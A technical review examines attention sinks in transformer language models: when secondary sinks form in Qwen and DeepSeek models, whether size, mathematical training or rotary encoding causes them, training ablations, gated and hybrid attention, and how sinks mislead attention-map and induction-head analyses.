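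The sink can also disappear and return after the layer where it first forms, which a single starting layer doesn't show. Once formed, it usually persists in Qwen2.5-7B, and it persists for most prompts in Qwen3-8B. In GLM-Z1-32B, every prompt examined had a sink in several separate stretches of layers. GLM-4-32B usually has one long stretch with short interruptions. In Qwen3.6-27B, where sinks rarely last, 11 of 50 prompts of 256 tokens had one at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. These larger models are less regular than the 7B and 8B models, but they also come from other families or, for Qwen3.6, have a different attention design.

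The layer where sinks first appear can affect the sink rate. If no head in Qwen3 forms a sink before layer 7, counting from 0, the highest possible sink rate is 81% with 36 layers and 89% with 64 (calculated). The rate could then be higher in the deeper model simply because the early layers make up a smaller share of the network. In Llama 3.1, this effect is too small to explain the trend. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found a sink in the 8B model at the first layer it measured. Even if the first two layers of that model had no sinks and the 405B model had no sink-free layers, the maximum would rise by only 6 percentage points (calculated), whereas the measured rate rose by 32.

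## Is size the cause, or are training and architecture?

Models in the same family often differ in training and design as well as size, so a trend across them may not be caused by size. Wong and colleagues propose training as another cause of secondary sinks. They write that these sinks are absent or very weak in small base models and become more prominent after further training on large amounts of mathematics. They think this suggests that secondary sinks support reasoning.

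### From Qwen2 to Qwen2-Math

Their evidence is the difference between Qwen2 and Qwen2-Math, Alibaba's specialised version of it. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba trained Qwen2-Math on about 700 billion tokens of mathematics and Qwen2.5-Math on more than 1 trillion. The table gives the published counts for the general and mathematical base models and two models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math further on worked-out reasoning. The rotary base is a setting that affects how a model encodes token positions.

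| Model | Rotary base | Secondary sinks, 30 AIME solutions | Secondary sinks, 500 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 10,000 | 356 | 1,739 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,000,000 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 10,000 | 68,709 | 114,579 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10,000 | 2,777 | 6,667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
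| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 32 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 | 95,854 | 149,922 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,000 | 1,284 | 5,807 |

More secondary sinks were detected in the mathematical version of all four general models. The count rises almost 10,000-fold between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B. But mathematical training does not have this effect in every family. No secondary sinks were detected in Mathstral, which Mistral specialised for mathematics, or in the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on worked-out reasoning.

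The new tokens are also unlikely to all be sinks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 3,195 flagged tokens per AIME solution, nearly three times as many as Qwen3-32B, and that many tokens cannot each receive a large share of the attention.

### Solutions longer than the models' limit

The mathematical models differ from the general ones in their position encoding too. Qwen, Llama and Mistral models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before computing attention scores, the model rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating a query and a key by the same extra angle leaves their score unchanged, so the encoding affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. In a head with d dimensions, the pairs turn at different speeds:

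angle per token for pair k = base^(−2k/d) radians, with k = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

A larger base slows the rotation of every pair except the first. In a head with 128 dimensions, the slowest pair turns 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens at a base of 10,000 and 0.3 degrees at a base of 1,000,000 (calculated).

The mathematical models also have a much lower limit on text length. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json* lists a limit of 4,096 tokens, while the model card *Qwen2.5 7B* gives 131,072 for the general model. Qwen2-Math probably has the same limit as Qwen2.5-Math, because a configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct also lists 4,096, with a base of 10,000. Long reasoning easily exceeds this limit. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports raising the limit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 16,384 because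 length limits were cutting off more than 30% of its answers during training.

The DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has a secondary sink at position 9,530, so at least one of the AIME solutions is more than twice as long as the limit. At a distance of 10,000 tokens, the slowest pair has turned by 66 degrees (calculated), compared with at most 27 degrees within the limit. The hidden states of a mathematical model may no longer behave normally in a text that long.

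Wong and colleagues do not say whether they shortened the solutions for these models, but the counts suggest they did not. If they had cut every solution at 4,096 tokens, the flagged tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B would make up at least 78% of the text (calculated). Counting flagged tokens separately before and after position 4,096 would show how many the excess length could explain.

The DeepSeek models suggest that a lack of training on texts of more than 4,096 tokens could explain many secondary sinks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same rotary base as its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but about one seventy-fifth as many secondary sinks on the AIME solutions. At 1.5 billion parameters, the count falls from 2,777 in the parent to zero in the DeepSeek model. A small base therefore doesn't by itself produce thousands of secondary sinks. DeepSeek trained both of its models on long solutions, which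 may have prepared them for texts of more than 4,096 tokens, but the training could also have reduced the count in some other way.

These falls don't fit well with the idea that secondary sinks support reasoning, because the models trained to reason at length have fewer of them than their parent models. Wong and colleagues also write that extensive post-training on reasoning data strengthens the phenomenon, but their AIME counts are mixed. The post-trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters have 13% to 29% more secondary sinks than their base models (calculated), while DeepSeek's versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have fewer than their parents, as does QwQ-32B.

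"Stronger" may refer to the attention each sink draws instead of the number of sinks, but the tables do not include attention.

Testing the mathematics claim would take little compute, because a suitable model already exists. *Qwen2.5 Math 7B RoPE 300k* (2025) describes a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a rotary base of 300,000 and a context of 32,000 tokens. If the 30 AIME solutions still produced about 95,000 flagged tokens in this variant, neither the small base nor the short limit could be the main cause. If the count fell sharply, mathematical training alone could not explain the original jump. A more complete test would be to train copies of one general model further on either mathematics or ordinary text, using each rotary base with both kinds of text and the same length limit throughout.

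### The dispute over rotary encoding

Some researchers attribute multiple sinks to the rotary base. Wong and colleagues cite *What Are You Sinking?* (2025), by Valeria Ruscio, Umberto Nanni and Fabrizio Silvestri, for the view that slower rotation, which a larger base produces, weakens the first token's advantage in attention scores. A model with a small base would then tend to have one strong sink on the first token, while a model with a larger base could develop others elsewhere in the text.

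Wong and colleagues consider their results for QwQ, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 consistent with this view, since all these models have a base of at least 1,000,000. They acknowledge that CodeLlama also has a base of 1,000,000 but no detected secondary sinks, and leave the discrepancy unexplained. Their tables contain many other exceptions. In all, 17 models with a base of 500,000 or more have no secondary sinks, while nine models with a base of 10,000 do (counted).

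The Qwen-Math models contradict the prediction more directly, because their base is a hundredth of the general models' base and their counts are far higher. But if most of their flagged tokens come from overlong input, they are poor evidence either way.

Qwen3-4B allows a closer comparison because Alibaba later released two versions of it with a RoPE base of 5,000,000 instead of 1,000,000. On the AIME solutions, the later versions have 80 and 81 secondary sinks, and the original has 105. In all three models, every secondary sink starts at layer 16. The later versions were also trained differently, but the larger base did not come with more secondary sinks or a different starting layer.

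*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tested whether rotary encoding causes first-token sinks. The researchers gave five models texts of 64 tokens without a start marker and rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. The sink rate fell from 82% to 79% in Qwen2-7B, stayed at 93% in Llama-2-7B and rose from 3% to 15% in Mistral-7B. None of the five models showed a drop of more than three percentage points. By contrast, forcing the sixteenth token in Qwen2-7B to attend only to itself raised that token's sink rate from zero to 51%.

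If the first token attracted attention because of its own rotation, changing that rotation should have weakened the sink. The result is therefore evidence against a rotary explanation of the first-token sink, but it is narrower than the title suggests. The experiment moved one key by at most 63 positions and changed neither the queries nor the base, so it does not test whether a larger base makes additional sinks more likely. The researchers also leave open whether sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text have the same cause as the one at the start.

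### One design trained in many ways

Training models from scratch can separate causes that vary together in released models. Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, usually on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe at a time. Their sink ratio is a version of the sink rate that counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text receives an average weight above 0.3. The table shows some of their results.

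| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
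| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers instead of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 heads of 256 dimensions | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| A gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

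Normalising only the inputs to queries and keys shrank the massive activations even more than the other two changes to normalisation, and the sinks again persisted. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. By contrast, when they removed short contexts from the training loss, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the sink ratio fell to 13%. Massive activations and sinks therefore need to be measured separately when comparing models with different recipes.

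Sinks don't require MLPs either, since the model with only attention layers had the highest sink ratio in the table. Sun and colleagues found that large values in this model built up over several layers, whereas an ordinary MLP can produce them in one step.

The size of each head had a strong effect. Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically: for a head to favour a sink consistently, the sink's key must lie apart from other keys in a direction that suits most queries, and more dimensions leave more room for this. With 32 heads throughout, increasing the dimension of each head from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. That comparison also changes the model's size, because the smaller heads remove about 2 billion parameters (calculated). The versions with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 16 heads of 256 keep the baseline's total attention width, and so its number of parameters.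 Their sink ratios were 11.0% and 52.1%, so the shape of the heads can matter even when the number of parameters doesn't change.

Researchers comparing model sizes should therefore check whether the head dimension changes too. It is 128 in all three Llama 3.1 models, so it cannot explain why their sink rate rises with size.

To test the effect of context length, Sun and colleagues varied which positions they included in the training loss. When they included positions from the start of the text, raising the maximum position from 256 to 4,096 increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. This is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' finding that the effect levels off at longer contexts. Excluding the early positions had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby tokens, because attention placed on the first token does not go to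 distant, irrelevant ones.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers always measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts. A model whose loss started at position 1,024 was never trained to predict from such a short context, so its low ratio may partly reflect the unfamiliar context length. Measuring attention from later positions would show whether the sinks are missing there too.

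A higher sink ratio is not a reliable sign of a better model, although Sun and colleagues call the ratio a proxy for how well the optimisation went. In their experiments, doubling the training data improved the model and raised the ratio, and a learning rate that was too low had the opposite effects. But keeping the learning rate at its peak instead of lowering it during training raised the ratio to 56.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.7. Replacing each MLP with a single linear layer raised the ratio to 58.9% and gave a much worse perplexity of 12.5.

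These experiments show that large differences in sinks can arise without a difference in model size. Doubling the training tokens alone added 17 percentage points, so a larger model that also trained on more data could have more sinks because of the extra data. But Sun and colleagues did not vary size independently, so their experiments don't show how much it would add. They also report only one value per setting, without repeated runs, and did not measure creation layers or lifetimes, which are needed to test the claim about sink levels.

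### Designs that alter or remove sinks

Gated attention gives a head another way to contribute nothing. The model computes a gate from the current hidden state and multiplies the head's output by it, so a gate near zero almost removes that output, wherever the head attends. Sun and colleagues found that a separate gate for each head reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4%, and a gate for each output channel reduced it to 4.5%. Perplexity barely changed. Gates with learned values that stay the same for every input left the ratio between 41% and 44%. A single input-dependent gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 31.2%, presumably because it cannot suppress one head without suppressing the others.

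A learned sink term changes softmax instead. It adds a quantity to the denominator that belongs to no token:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(b) + exp(s_i0) + … + exp(s_ii)]

Each head learns its own value of b. If ten tokens all score 0 and b is 5, the tokens receive only 6% of the weight between them (calculated), and the remaining 94% adds nothing to the output. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has such a term. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* cites GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, as signs of growing interest in reducing sinks. The term removes one reason to put spare attention on the first token, but a trained model may still do so.

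Hybrid linear attention changes where in the network the pattern appears. A linear attention layer summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so long texts take less computation. A hybrid model combines these layers with a few layers of full attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tracked the token that received the most attention in each text. In ten models with full attention in one layer out of 12, that token's activations peaked immediately before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases.

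At one peak in one model, layer 11 wrote a large value into a token's hidden state, the full attention in layer 12 used that token as a sink, and an opposite update in layer 12 then mostly cancelled the value. Activations stayed higher between peaks when full attention was more frequent. In models with 1.3 billion parameters that used Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the level between peaks averaged 18% of the lower of the two neighbouring peaks when one layer in 12 had full attention, and 78% when one in three did.

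Su and colleagues also trained models with 340 million parameters that had a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The peak moved with that layer. This is good evidence that the architecture sets the peak's location, because the models differed only in where the layer was. Adding output gates to the full-attention layers made the peak much smaller but did not remove it.

They found the same arrangement in 12 released models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, the peaks followed the full-attention layers, but their height did not rise or fall steadily with size. In this kind of model, the layer plan is a better predictor of where massive activations appear than parameter count. Repeated writing and cancelling may also explain why the first-token sink can disappear and return in Qwen3.6-27B, which has full attention in a quarter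 of its layers.

### A pattern in Qwen's weights

Ding compared 11 Qwen models and found a group of very small weights in the early MLPs of all seven models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, but in none of the four with 1.5 billion. The group does not depend on mathematical training. In one early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of the MLP's neurons had weights about ten times smaller than usual.

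Ding describes the distribution of weights by a shape value, which is about 1.2 for random starting weights and lower when many weights are very small. The lowest value in the early layers is nearly the same in Qwen2-7B (0.53) and Qwen2-Math-7B (0.52), although the second model has thousands of times more flagged tokens. The small weights therefore cannot explain this increase. They are not necessary for secondary sinks either, since the two Qwen-Math models with 1.5 billion parameters have such sinks without the unusual weight distribution.

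Ding calls the secondary sinks of Wong and colleagues a related observation, not a replication. The small weights are in the first seven layers, whereas most general Qwen models that have secondary sinks form them in much deeper layers. Still, the weights change between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, close to the size at which secondary sinks first appear in general Qwen models. Ding notes that model generation, depth and training recipe vary along with size in this group, so Alibaba may have trained its smallest models differently. Wong and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model with the unusual weights. If it has no secondary sinks, the two changes happen at different sizes.

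### An earlier case of size and training

Researchers have already had a similar debate about outlier features, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the hidden state. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues linked the spread of these outliers through a network to a size of about 6.7 billion parameters. A year later, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues found that the outliers also depended on training choices. The results of Sun and colleagues fit that finding. When they trained their model without weight decay, a routine method for keeping weights small, the largest activation more than tripled even though the model's size stayed the same.

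### The comparison that would isolate size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes, for instance 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with the same data, tokenizer, context length, rotary base, head dimension and normalisation. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, so one series should vary only the number of layers and another only the width. Each size would need several runs from different random starting weights, to check whether the differences between sizes are larger than the differences between runs of the same size.

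The best learning rate may change with model size, so the researchers would have to tune it for each model. The amount of data is harder to choose. If every model is trained on the same number of tokens, the larger ones may be further from fully trained. If the number grows with size, more data could raise the sink ratio by itself, as it did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Running both versions would show whether the trend depends on this choice.

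The test texts should fit within every model's length limit and include ordinary prose as well as mathematics. Researchers should use attention weights to confirm that the tokens they flag are sinks, then compare creation layers and lifetimes for equal numbers of sinks from each model. They would also need a recipe that produces secondary sinks. Qwen's is the obvious candidate, but Ding lists its training data as undisclosed, so outsiders could only approximate the recipe.

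Among existing model families, Pythia comes closest to varying only in size. The five models that Ding analysed, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same public dataset. They still differ in learning rate, and depth does not rise steadily with size, since the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24. Wong and colleagues did not include Pythia, so it is not yet known whether these models have secondary sinks.

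## What does attention to a sink say about what a head is doing?

An attention weight alone does not show how much a token contributes to a head's output, because value vectors differ greatly in length. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so a sink can receive most of a head's attention but contribute little to its output.

### Weight and contribution

After a head has averaged the values, an output matrix W_O converts the result into the coordinates of the hidden state. Token j therefore adds this vector to the hidden state of token i:

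contribution of j to i = a_ij × (W_O v_j)

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink and 0.2 to a word, and the transformed value W_O v_j has length 0.1 for the sink and 2 for the word. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the word contributes one of length 0.4. The sink looks four times as important as the word in the attention map, but its contribution is a fifth as long.

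Contribution lengths are a better guide than weights, but they are still rough because vectors can cancel. In the example, the head's total output could have any length from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the angle between the two vectors. The effect also depends on the hidden state that receives the output. A vector of length 0.4 has a much larger effect on a hidden state of length 1 than on one of length 1,000.

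Some sinks have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detects a model's false statements from its sink scores. These scores are computed from attention weights alone, yet the classifier relies more on sinks with long value vectors. One therefore has to measure a sink's value vector and can't assume that it is close to zero.

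### What happens when the sink is left out of the map

A bright sink column makes everything else in an attention map look dark. A common remedy is to delete the column and rescale each row so that the remaining weights add up to one, but this makes small weights look large in rows where most of the attention went to the sink.

Suppose one token gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink, 0.03 to word A and 0.02 to word B. Another gives 0.1 to the sink, 0.54 to word A and 0.36 to word B. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives both tokens the same weights, 0.6 for word A and 0.4 for word B, even though the two words contribute 18 times as much to the second token as to the first.

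Rescaling a row has the same effect as removing the sink from the softmax denominator. The new map therefore shows what the head would have done if it could not attend to the sink, a computation the model never carried out.

It is safer to hide the sink's column without rescaling, use one colour scale for all rows, and print its share beside each row. Plotting the lengths of the contributions is better still, because it corrects both errors.

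### Heads that mostly do nothing

The most common explanation of a sink is that it lets a head switch itself off. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the start-of-text marker. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little by default. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement and call the default an approximate no-op, the term Clark and colleagues used for attention to separators in BERT.

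For most tokens, this head's map shows only a bright first column. If 1% of the tokens in a text followed an apostrophe, a map averaged over the text would show almost only the sink, even though the head does its work on that 1%. It would be wrong to conclude from the averaged map that the head gathers information from the start marker or that it is useless.

Whether a head is active may also depend on the text as a whole. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, cites a head in Llama 2 7B that Tianyu Guo and colleagues described in 2024. The head has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. Someone who tested it only on Wikipedia text would think it never does anything.

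### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

Ran-Milo turned this on-off behaviour into a mathematical task. The input is a sequence of vectors that starts with a fixed marker and has a trigger at a random later position. The trigger and the ordinary tokens carry random content, and three further coordinates show whether a vector is the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all vectors so far except the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero. If two ordinary tokens have contents 4 and 1 and the trigger after them has content 1, the output at the trigger should have content 2.

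A softmax head should return zero at the ordinary positions, but its weights must add up to one, so it always returns an average of some values. That average would be zero if all ordinary tokens had a value of zero. However, the head has only one value matrix, and it must use those same tokens' values to compute the average at the trigger. The marker is the only token whose value is not used in that average, so the head can give it a value of zero and put nearly all its weight there until the trigger arrives.

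Ran-Milo proved that a model with one attention layer can solve the task only by attending to the marker at non-trigger positions. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which every such model gives the marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs. The proof is by contradiction. If a non-trigger position gave some ordinary token a substantial weight, that token's value would have to be almost zero to keep the output near zero. This would hold for a range of possible contents, including two tokens that differ clearly in one coordinate. When a trigger followed, the model would then give almost the same answer for both, apart from a component that depends only on the trigger, although the correct averages differ.

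For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has such a sink, at one or more non-trigger positions, and it does not identify the layer. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no attention to the marker. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so all of a token's weights can be zero at once. The requirement that softmax weights add up to one therefore causes the sink in this task.

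On sequences of 16 tokens, the trained one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention weight on the marker at every non-trigger position. The ReLU version was about as accurate but put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer had no sink, although others did.

The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The theorems cover only models with single-head attention layers and no MLPs or normalisation. In the multi-layer model as defined, each layer's output replaces the hidden state instead of being added to it, although the multi-layer experiments did add it. The error is the largest at any position in any possible input, whereas a language model can tolerate many small errors. The title is also broader than the result, which applies to one task, though Ran-Milo expects similar tasks to behave the same way.

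The theorem shows that a head needs a sink if it must stay silent in most places and average its context in others. The converse does not follow, so a sink in an attention map does not prove that the head is silent. The theorem does not address heads that use a sink for some other purpose. It covers only the sink on the marker at the start, and Ran-Milo leaves secondary sinks to future work.

### Catch, tag, release

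Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose another purpose for sinks that appear later in a text. They suggest that such a sink "catches" the attention of a group of tokens. The head "tags" these tokens with a common vector by copying the sink's value into each of them. It then "releases" the tokens, which keep the tag as they pass through the network, so a later layer can use it to select them.

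They show how this could work in a model with two attention layers. The task is to average the numbers that come after a separator. Take the sequence 3, 1, separator, 2, 4, for which the answer is 3. Each number x starts as the pair (x, −1), where the second coordinate is reserved for the tag. The separator starts as (0, −s), with s set here to 30. The calculation runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, a token's attention score for another token is the product of their pairs, coordinate by coordinate, added together. The numbers 2 and 4 each have a score of 30 with the separator and at most 17 with any number, so nearly all their attention goes to the separator.
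2. The separator's value is (0, 30). Adding it turns 2 into about (2, 29) and 4 into about (4, 29).
3. The numbers 3 and 1 come before the separator and cannot attend to it. They become (3, 0) and (1, 0). The separator attends to itself and becomes (0, 0).
4. In the second layer, the last token's scores are proportional to the other tokens' tags. It therefore splits its attention evenly between 2 and 4, and the values in this layer contain only the number, so the output is 3.

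In this example the separator meets the usual description of a sink, because it has no content and every later token attends to it. But its value vector is long, and the head that attends to it is doing something essential, since without that value the second layer could not tell the two groups of numbers apart.

The paper's abstract claims that simple tasks such as averaging "necessitate" the mechanism. The theorem shows less than this. It proves that particular weights solve the task as s grows, but other weights might solve it too. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), is more careful, describing a small problem that the mechanism can solve and in which it emerges through training.

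The evidence from a real model comes from one head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, where Zhang and colleagues found two sinks. When they coloured each token by the main directions in which the head's outputs varied, the colours separated the tokens that attended to one sink from those that attended to the other. The input to the MLP of layer 17 showed a similar grouping.

The grouping in the head's own output is almost guaranteed. If two tokens give most of their attention to the same sink, the head returns nearly the same vector for both, unless the sink's value vector is close to zero. The grouping in layer 17 is more interesting, but the tag may not have caused it. Tokens that share a sink may resemble each other because they lie in the same part of the text. Removing the tag in layer 3 and checking whether the groups still form in layer 17 would settle this.

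Zhang and colleagues did intervene, though less directly, by compressing Phi-3 Medium by half with three pruning methods, which set many weights to zero. One of them, OATS, also keeps a compact approximation of the broad structure of each weight matrix. In a head of layer 36, a sink survived under OATS and disappeared under the other two. The three compressed models scored similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model began to outscore the other two, and the model compressed with SparseGPT, one of the other methods, did not improve at all.

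This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart. But the pruning methods changed weights throughout the network, and the structure that OATS preserves probably supports much besides sinks. A cleaner test would remove only the sink's contribution and leave the rest of the model intact.

According to the NeurIPS abstract, probes found meaningful information in the tags, such as whether a statement is true. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. The abstract also reports that in reasoning models the mechanism spans more heads and accounts for more of the variation between tokens.

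Zhang and colleagues accept the switch-off explanation for the first token but argue that it leaves later sinks unexplained, since a head needs only one place to put spare attention. That argument assumes that each sink has its own purpose. A later token that acquires the same massive activations as the first has nearly the same key, so it would attract spare attention whether or not the model needed a second sink.

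### How to distinguish the explanations in one head

There is a third possibility, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to earlier work. A head might use the first token to add the same vector to every later token, like a constant term in an equation. The three explanations lead to different predictions for the tokens that attend mainly to a sink:

| Measurement or test | Head does nothing | Head adds a constant | Head marks groups |
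|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sink's contribution | Close to zero | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tokens that receive the vector | Unimportant | Nearly all | Some but not others, or different vectors for different groups |
| Set the sink's contribution to zero | Little effect | Effect | Effect |
| Give every token the head's average output | Little effect | Little effect | Effect |
| Exchange the outputs of two groups | Little effect | Little effect | Later layers treat the tokens as members of the other group |

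The last test would be the most persuasive evidence for a tag, because the predicted result is a particular change rather than just damage. "Effect" should mean a change in the behaviour the head supposedly supports, such as keeping two examples apart.

These tests apply only at tokens where the head attends to the sink. Replacing the apostrophe head's output at every token would also remove its effect after apostrophes, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that its sink carries a tag. The sink's contribution should also be set to zero without changing the attention weights. If the sink were masked instead, softmax would redistribute its weight to the other tokens. In the earlier row with weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, masking would make the contributions of the two words 20 times as large and turn a nearly inactive head into an active one.

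### Induction heads hidden among the sinks

Sinks also make it harder to tell which heads do a particular job. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu looked for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie", the token after the first "Marie", and makes it more likely to be predicted next.

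Xu tested three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total but activates only some of them for each token. Each of the 2,000 test sequences had 256 random tokens, in which a pair A B occurred once and A occurred again later. For each head, Xu compared the attention to certain positions with what they would get if attention were spread evenly. The positions included the token after the earlier A (induction), the previous token, the earlier A (duplicate-token) and the first token of the sequence.

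Assigning each head to the class where its ratio is highest makes most of them first-token heads. Xu gives their share as 52% to 81%. In the finished models, it is 58% for Pythia, 81% for OLMo and 76% for OLMoE. Only three induction heads in the finished Pythia model passed Xu's threshold, along with three in OLMo and four in OLMoE.

A head can be both a first-token head and an induction head. Suppose that at the second A a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the induction target and 0.2 to the other 254 tokens together. The first token then gets about 640 times the average attention for the other tokens, and the induction target about 380 times (calculated). Sorting heads by their strongest pattern would label this one a first-token head. But if the transformed values have length 0.1 at the first token and 2 at the target, the head contributes 0.05 from the first token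 and 0.6 from the target, so its main effect is induction.

Xu therefore recommends screening all heads for one capability at a time. Every head whose induction ratio is at least 50 counts as an induction candidate, even if its first-token ratio is higher.

The large share of first-token heads needs careful interpretation. A head counts as one if its ratio is at least 30, which in these texts means that the first token gets at least about 11% of the head's attention (calculated with the other tokens' average as the baseline). That is far below the 30% that a sink rate usually requires. The sequences are also random, so heads that respond to grammar or meaning find little to respond to and may attend to the first token instead. More of them might be active in ordinary text.

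### When induction heads become sinks

Xu also measured the heads at up to ten points during training. In OLMo, three induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens of training, when no head counted as a first-token head. First-token heads made up 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at the next measurement, at 264 billion. In OLMoE, induction heads were present at 20 billion tokens, the earliest version available, and more than half of all heads were first-token heads by 419 billion. Pythia had both kinds by about 6 billion tokens, and the earlier measurements are too far apart to show which came first.

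The two kinds of head therefore form at different times in at least two of the models. In OLMo, induction heads can evidently work before strong first-token heads exist. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, because an early induction head need not be close to error-free, and Xu measured attention at the repeated token, where an induction head should be active, not at positions where it should be inactive.

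Some induction heads lost their pattern later in training, and what they turned into mattered. Xu switched off groups of heads by setting their output to zero and measured how often the model still completed the repeated pair:

| Heads | Effect on accuracy when they first passed the induction test | Effect at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia heads that became first-token heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
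| One OLMoE head that became a first-token head | not reported | −0.3 points |
| One OLMoE head that became a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 points |
| One OLMoE head that was always a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.2 points |

The heads that became sinks had stopped contributing to induction, as the switch-off explanation predicts. The OLMoE head in the second row still gave the induction target 20 times the baseline attention at the end, but removing it made hardly any difference, so a visible pattern doesn't prove that a head is useful.

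A head can also matter for induction without passing the induction test. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, a step that induction needs. Removing either of the two duplicate-token heads in the table clearly reduced accuracy, although neither would have passed the test at the end of training. Screening by capability finds heads that a ranking misses, but it can still miss heads that perform a different step of the same task.

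These effects are small in absolute terms because the finished models completed the pair only about 4% to 5% of the time. Xu compared them with the effects of removing random heads from the same layers, which makes the contrast more convincing. However, each model had only one training run, and only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads.

In all three models, layers 0 and 1 had no first-token heads at any point in training, which Xu attributes to the architecture. But the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer and attends to the start marker by default, so a head's depth alone is not enough to rule out a sink.

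### Secondary sinks that look like reasoning steps

A sink on the first token is fairly easy to recognise, but a secondary sink can fall in the middle of an argument, where it is easier to mistake for evidence. For example, when the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model writes the answer to a math problem, many tokens near the end attend at layer 30 to a line break or a "1" more than a thousand tokens into the solution. Someone studying which earlier steps the model relies on could mistake this attention for evidence that it is using the calculation at that point.

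If the token became a sink at layer 22, its key now resembles the first token's, so a simpler explanation may be that later tokens attend to it for the same reason they attend to the start marker.

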